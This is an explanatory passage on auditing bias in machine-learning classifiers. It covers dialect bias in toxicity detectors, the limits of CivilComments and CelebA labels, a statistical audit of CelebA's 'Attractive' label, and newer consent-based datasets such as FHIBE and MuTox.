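There is good evidence that classifiers do react to dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. They trained one classifier on each of two Twitter datasets and measured how often it wrongly flagged tweets in each dialect:

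| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 99,996 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate overall on tweets in African American English (94.3% versus 87.5%). Its training data came from a search for hate-speech terms, and 77% of the tweets were labeled "offensive", so a classifier that flagged too many tweets could still be right most of the time.

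One weakness of these false positive rates is that Sap and colleagues inferred dialect from a tweet's words, and some words that mark the dialect are also words that raters tend to find offensive. They therefore ran the classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey. Both classifiers gave the "offensive" or "abusive" label about 1.5 times as much probability on tweets by African Americans as on tweets by White people. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the ratio shows a difference in the classifiers' output, which counts as bias only if the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

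*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same tendency in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested the widely used model toxic-bert, which scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic on average as standard American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that the problem extends beyond moderation to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Their accuracy in matching human preferences was 4% lower on average for texts in African American Language.

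Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, report that changing "I can't forget you" to "Cant fuhgit you" raised the toxicity score from 0.04 to 0.24 in Perspective and from 0.02 to 0.53 in Detoxify Unbiased, an open-source model meant to reduce bias. Neither sentence mentions an identity, so CivilComments-WILDS would not put either in any of its 16 groups.

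Resende and colleagues also counted expressions from a dictionary of African American English in tweets, film reviews on YouTube and recorded interviews. On Twitter, the highest-scoring fifth of tweets had Perspective scores of at least 0.25 if they contained no such expressions and at least about 0.55 if they contained one or more. The interviews provide weaker evidence because Black speakers used slightly fewer dictionary expressions per interview than White speakers from Ohio (434 versus 480), which makes the count a poor marker of dialect there.

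Without user IDs, an evaluator also cannot check whether a few prolific writers account for much of the toxicity in a CivilComments subgroup. In another hate-speech dataset, according to Hartmann and colleagues, a single author wrote 90% of the racist tweets.

### Who is mentioned and who is attacked

A low true positive rate for comments that mention Muslims does not by itself show that a site leaves up abuse of Muslims, because the toxicity label does not record whom a comment attacks.

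An evaluator can better identify attacks on a particular group by keeping only comments that mention a single identity and that at least half of the raters called an identity attack. The evaluator would still be inferring the target, because raters marked the attack and the identities in separate questions. Identity attacks are also rare, so some subgroups would become very small.

Newer datasets label the target directly. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to choose the kind of group that a text targets, such as religion, ethnicity or disability, or to choose "no target". A label like this distinguishes an attack on a religious group from an insult in a discussion about religion.

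Some attacks do not explicitly mention an identity. Hartmann and colleagues quote a sentence from another dataset that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without naming a race. All five commercial services they tested tended to miss such implicit hate speech, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. If CivilComments raters did not connect a coded remark with a group, that remark cannot affect the group's score.

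### How far results from these comments carry over

CivilComments consists of English-language news comments from 2015 to 2017, so it can't contain slurs or coded phrases invented later, and it gives no evidence of how a classifier handles Spanish or teenagers' chat messages.

The size of a gap can depend on the kind of text, even when the classifier stays the same. Resende and colleagues found larger gaps on Twitter and YouTube than in interviews. A site that wants to know how many harmless comments it removes today therefore needs a recent sample of its own comments. CivilComments is more useful as an early warning. If a classifier flags harmless news comments far more often when they mention gay people, its developer has a specific fault to look for in the site's sample.

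### What CelebA records about people

Perceived gender is the only demographic attribute in CelebA that evaluators widely use. It has two values, and Park and He stress that this excludes non-binary people. "Young" is also an annotator's judgement and gives no age in years, so an evaluator cannot use it to tell whether a classifier starts to fail at 50 or at 70.

CelebA has no label for race and no measurement of skin tone. The nearest attribute is "Pale Skin", which Park and He say is not a validated measure of either. The lack of a race label is defensible. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) also leaves out race, on the grounds that it is not visually clear and that wrong guesses can distress people, but it does record perceived skin tone. Because CelebA has no skin tone measurement, an evaluator cannot use it to look for a gap like the one in *Gender Shades*.

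The people in CelebA are celebrities, often with professional styling and lighting. A face classifier in a phone or a security camera will process images of many people without either.

### What the hair-colour task can show

The task can be defended as a controlled test of how a classifier uses a misleading cue, though it has little practical value in itself because few companies need to know whether a person is blond. The cue, gender, is known and agrees with the label for 98% of men in the training set, and there are enough exceptions to measure what happens when it fails. A training method that makes a model rely less on gender here may also help where the cue matters more, such as in a hospital system that treats "woman" as evidence for "nurse".

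This is a good reason to keep using the task to study training methods. The control is only partial, though, because men and women in CelebA also differ in makeup, hair length and clothing. The size of the gap also reflects how rare blond men are in this dataset. A 50-point gap on CelebA can't predict the size of the gap in a face-recognition product, or even which gender would do worse.

Results from a newer dataset illustrate that last point. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) tested models on several face tasks. Models that find faces in a picture did worse on people who use "he", and for one model a significant reason was that more of them were bald. Models that check whether two photographs show the same person did worse on people who use "she", because their hairstyles varied more.

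### The audit of "Attractive"

CelebA's "Attractive" label has no right answer, unlike hair colour, which usually does. Park and He examined whether annotators associated "Attractive" with different traits in women and men.

They used their seven clusters of attributes, or bundles, and assigned each photograph to the bundle with the largest share of its attributes present. The comparison that matters most is between the bundle with youth and makeup and the one with age and facial hair. For a photograph in bundle $k$, they modelled the probability $p$ of the label "Attractive" as

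$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_k + \gamma M + \delta_k M ,$$

where $M$ is 1 for men and 0 for women. The youth bundle is the baseline, with $\beta_k$ and $\delta_k$ set to zero. The coefficient $\beta_k$ measures how another bundle changes the log odds for women, and $\delta_k$ measures how much that change differs for men.

The baseline $\beta_0$ is 1.081 and $\gamma$ is −2.008, so in the youth bundle women receive the label far more often than men. For the age and facial-hair bundle, $\beta_k$ is −3.854 and $\delta_k$ is +2.571. The model then gives these probabilities:

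| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Youth and makeup bundle | 74.7% | 28.4% |
| Age and facial-hair bundle | 5.9% | 9.9% |
| Odds in the second bundle relative to the first | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Women receive the label more often overall, but moving from the first bundle to the second cuts their odds by 98%, compared with 72% for men. Park and He interpret this as consistent with a double standard that ties women's attractiveness more closely to youth and feminine presentation.

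The comparison depends on very few women. When Park and He rebuilt the bundles without the "Male" attribute, the pattern remained, but only 255 of the 21,030 photographs in the equivalent bundle were labelled as women. Some of those may show mislabelled men. Wu and colleagues found one man labelled as a woman in 563 photographs. At that rate CelebA would have about 200 such errors, and the mislabelled men with beards or neckties would tend to fall into this bundle. One error is too few for a reliable estimate, but it is reason to check the 255 photographs before relying on the coefficient. Women and men in the same bundle may also have different attributes from it, and Park and He do not claim that annotators would judge otherwise similar people differently.

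Park and He also trained a ResNet-18 to predict the label from the photographs. They report accuracy and average precision, which summarizes the precision of a classifier's positive answers as its threshold varies:

| Subgroup | Accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Young women | 81.2% | 0.95 |
| Young men | 77.2% | 0.80 |
| Older women | 80.3% | 0.80 |
| Older men | 92.0% | 0.40 |

Older men have both the highest accuracy and the lowest average precision, probably because annotators called few of them attractive. If annotators had called 8% of them attractive, a classifier that never gave an older man that label would be 92% accurate on this group.

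The same rarity lowers average precision. Suppose a classifier finds half of the people labelled attractive in each subgroup and wrongly classifies 5% of the others as attractive. If 8% of older men and 80% of young women have the label, 47% of its positive predictions are correct for the men and 98% for the women, although its error rates are the same for both groups. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.08 for the men and 0.80 for the women. As Park and He caution, the 0.40 therefore does not prove that the model ranks older men badly. AUC would be a better comparison because it does not depend on how common the label is.

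### Why a disparity score cannot fault a biased label

Every metric in the evaluation compares the classifier's predictions with the labels, so if the labels reflect a double standard, a classifier that reproduces them exactly gets a perfect score.

Suppose annotators label 10 of 100 older women and 30 of 100 older men attractive, although a single standard would have picked 30 of each. A model that reproduces these labels exactly has 100% accuracy in every group and satisfies equalized odds. A second model applies the single standard and picks 30 women, including the 10 that the annotators chose. The other 20 count as errors, so its accuracy on the 90 women not labeled attractive is 78%. The first model therefore has the higher worst-group accuracy, and training the second to improve on this metric would push it towards the annotators' double standard.

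More raters would not solve this if they all share the standard. An evaluator has to examine how the labels were produced, for instance by changing what raters know. Sap and colleagues did this with 1,351 tweets. When raters saw only the text of tweets in African American English, they said the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. The figure was 33.1% when they also saw the likely dialect, and 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the writer's likely race. About three quarters of the raters were White, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures aren't necessarily the right ones. But a model that perfectly matched the text-only answers would show no errors when scored against them, even though raters answer differently once they know the dialect.

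Toxicity labels also vary with raters' beliefs. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), an overview of research on moderation, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A site that trained and tested a classifier on such raters' labels would not see either bias in its test scores.

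### Datasets that repair some of these faults

Three newer datasets each address some of the gaps: FACET, from Meta; FHIBE, which Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI published in *Nature*; and a set of group labels for MuTox, a collection of short speech recordings. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) describes the MuTox labels.

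| | FACET | FHIBE | MuTox group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 32,000 images, 50,000 people | 10,318 images, 1,981 people | 1,954 clips, English and Spanish |
| Consent of the people recorded | No | Yes, and they can withdraw | Not described |
| Identity labels | Perceived gender, age group and skin tone | Self-reported pronouns, age and ancestry, plus skin tone | Groups that the speaker mentions |
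| Who supplied them | Trained annotators in six countries | The people in the photographs | The researchers themselves |

FACET covers people in everyday scenes and 52 categories such as nurse and guitarist. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, recognised dancers 21.7 percentage points more often when they looked stereotypically female, and gardeners 16.4 points more often when they looked stereotypically male. A second model was tested on drawing a box around each person. When the box had to fit closely, the model succeeded for 85.0% of people with the lightest skin and 80.4% of those with the darkest. When a looser fit was allowed, the figures were 98.4% and 96.5%, so most of the gap came from how closely the boxes fit.

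FACET's main weakness is that its labels are still other people's perceptions. FHIBE replaces most of these perceived labels with what people reported about themselves. Its photographs come from 81 countries and areas, with 45% from Africa. Xiang and colleagues found that models often performed worst on older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry, but the pattern varied between models.

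Models that detect people did better on lighter skin in FACET but on darker skin in FHIBE. Xiang and colleagues traced much of the variation in performance to poses and hidden body parts. For one model, they found no significant difference between skin tones among FHIBE images that showed most of the body. An auditor who used only one of the datasets could have reported a skin-tone gap in either direction, depending on which one they chose.

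FHIBE has 1,234 combinations of age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images each. At an accuracy of 80%, nine images give a margin of error of about 26 points. People in the images tend to stand in the centre and close to the camera, and models often scored higher on them than on images from the web. Collecting the images with consent, checking them and doing the legal work cost about $758,500, or $74 for each image in the final dataset, not counting the work of 25 staff.

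FHIBE also does not replace CelebA for the hair-colour task. It records 13 hair colours, but 85% of its images come from Africa, Asia and Oceania, so it probably contains few blond men.

The MuTox labels improve on CivilComments in a different way, because the researchers listened to each clip, discussed difficult cases and could answer "cannot say". All three annotators for a language initially agreed about toxicity on only 66% of clips. Bell and colleagues then compared two classifiers trained on both speech and text. The one that received both audio and a transcript during testing flagged no harmless clips that mentioned Muslims, while the one that received only a transcript flagged them more often than clips that mentioned no group. Correcting the transcripts hardly helped, so the missing tone of voice probably mattered more than transcription errors.

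Detoxify, trained partly on CivilComments, had a low false positive rate on these clips and an even lower one on clips that mentioned a group. The over-flagging found with CivilComments therefore does not appear in every setting. These results are exploratory, come from a small sample, and were not tested for significance, and many of the clips came from sermons or Bible readings.

The MuTox labels also record whom a speaker mentions rather than who is speaking, so a remark about "this guy" counts as a gender mention. The researchers avoided guessing the speaker's identity and therefore often marked reclaimed slurs "cannot say". As a result, the labels cannot show whether a classifier penalizes people for using such words about themselves.

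### Matching claims to data

An auditor can start from the claim and choose the data that would support it:

| Claim about a classifier | Data that can support it |
|---|---|
| It flags harmless English news comments more often when they mention Muslims | CivilComments |
| It removes more harmless comments by Muslims | Comments whose writers reported their religion |
| It leaves up more abuse of Muslims | Toxic comments with a label for the target |
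| It over-flags comments about Muslims on a particular site today | A recent labelled sample from that site |
| A training method reduces reliance on a known misleading cue | CelebA, together with other datasets |
| A face detector misses more people with darker skin | FHIBE, and photographs from the detector's actual use |
| An attractiveness score applies one standard to everyone | A study of how people assign the label, since error rates cannot settle it |

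The second claim matters most to people who write comments, and a site can test it. It could invite users to report their identity and draw a random sample of their comments, including ones it removed. Raters who know the relevant dialects would then label the comments. For about an 80% chance of detecting the hypothetical difference between 9% and 5.8%, the site would need roughly 1,050 harmless comments from each group of writers, or more if many came from the same people. It would also have to check whether users who take part write like those who don't.
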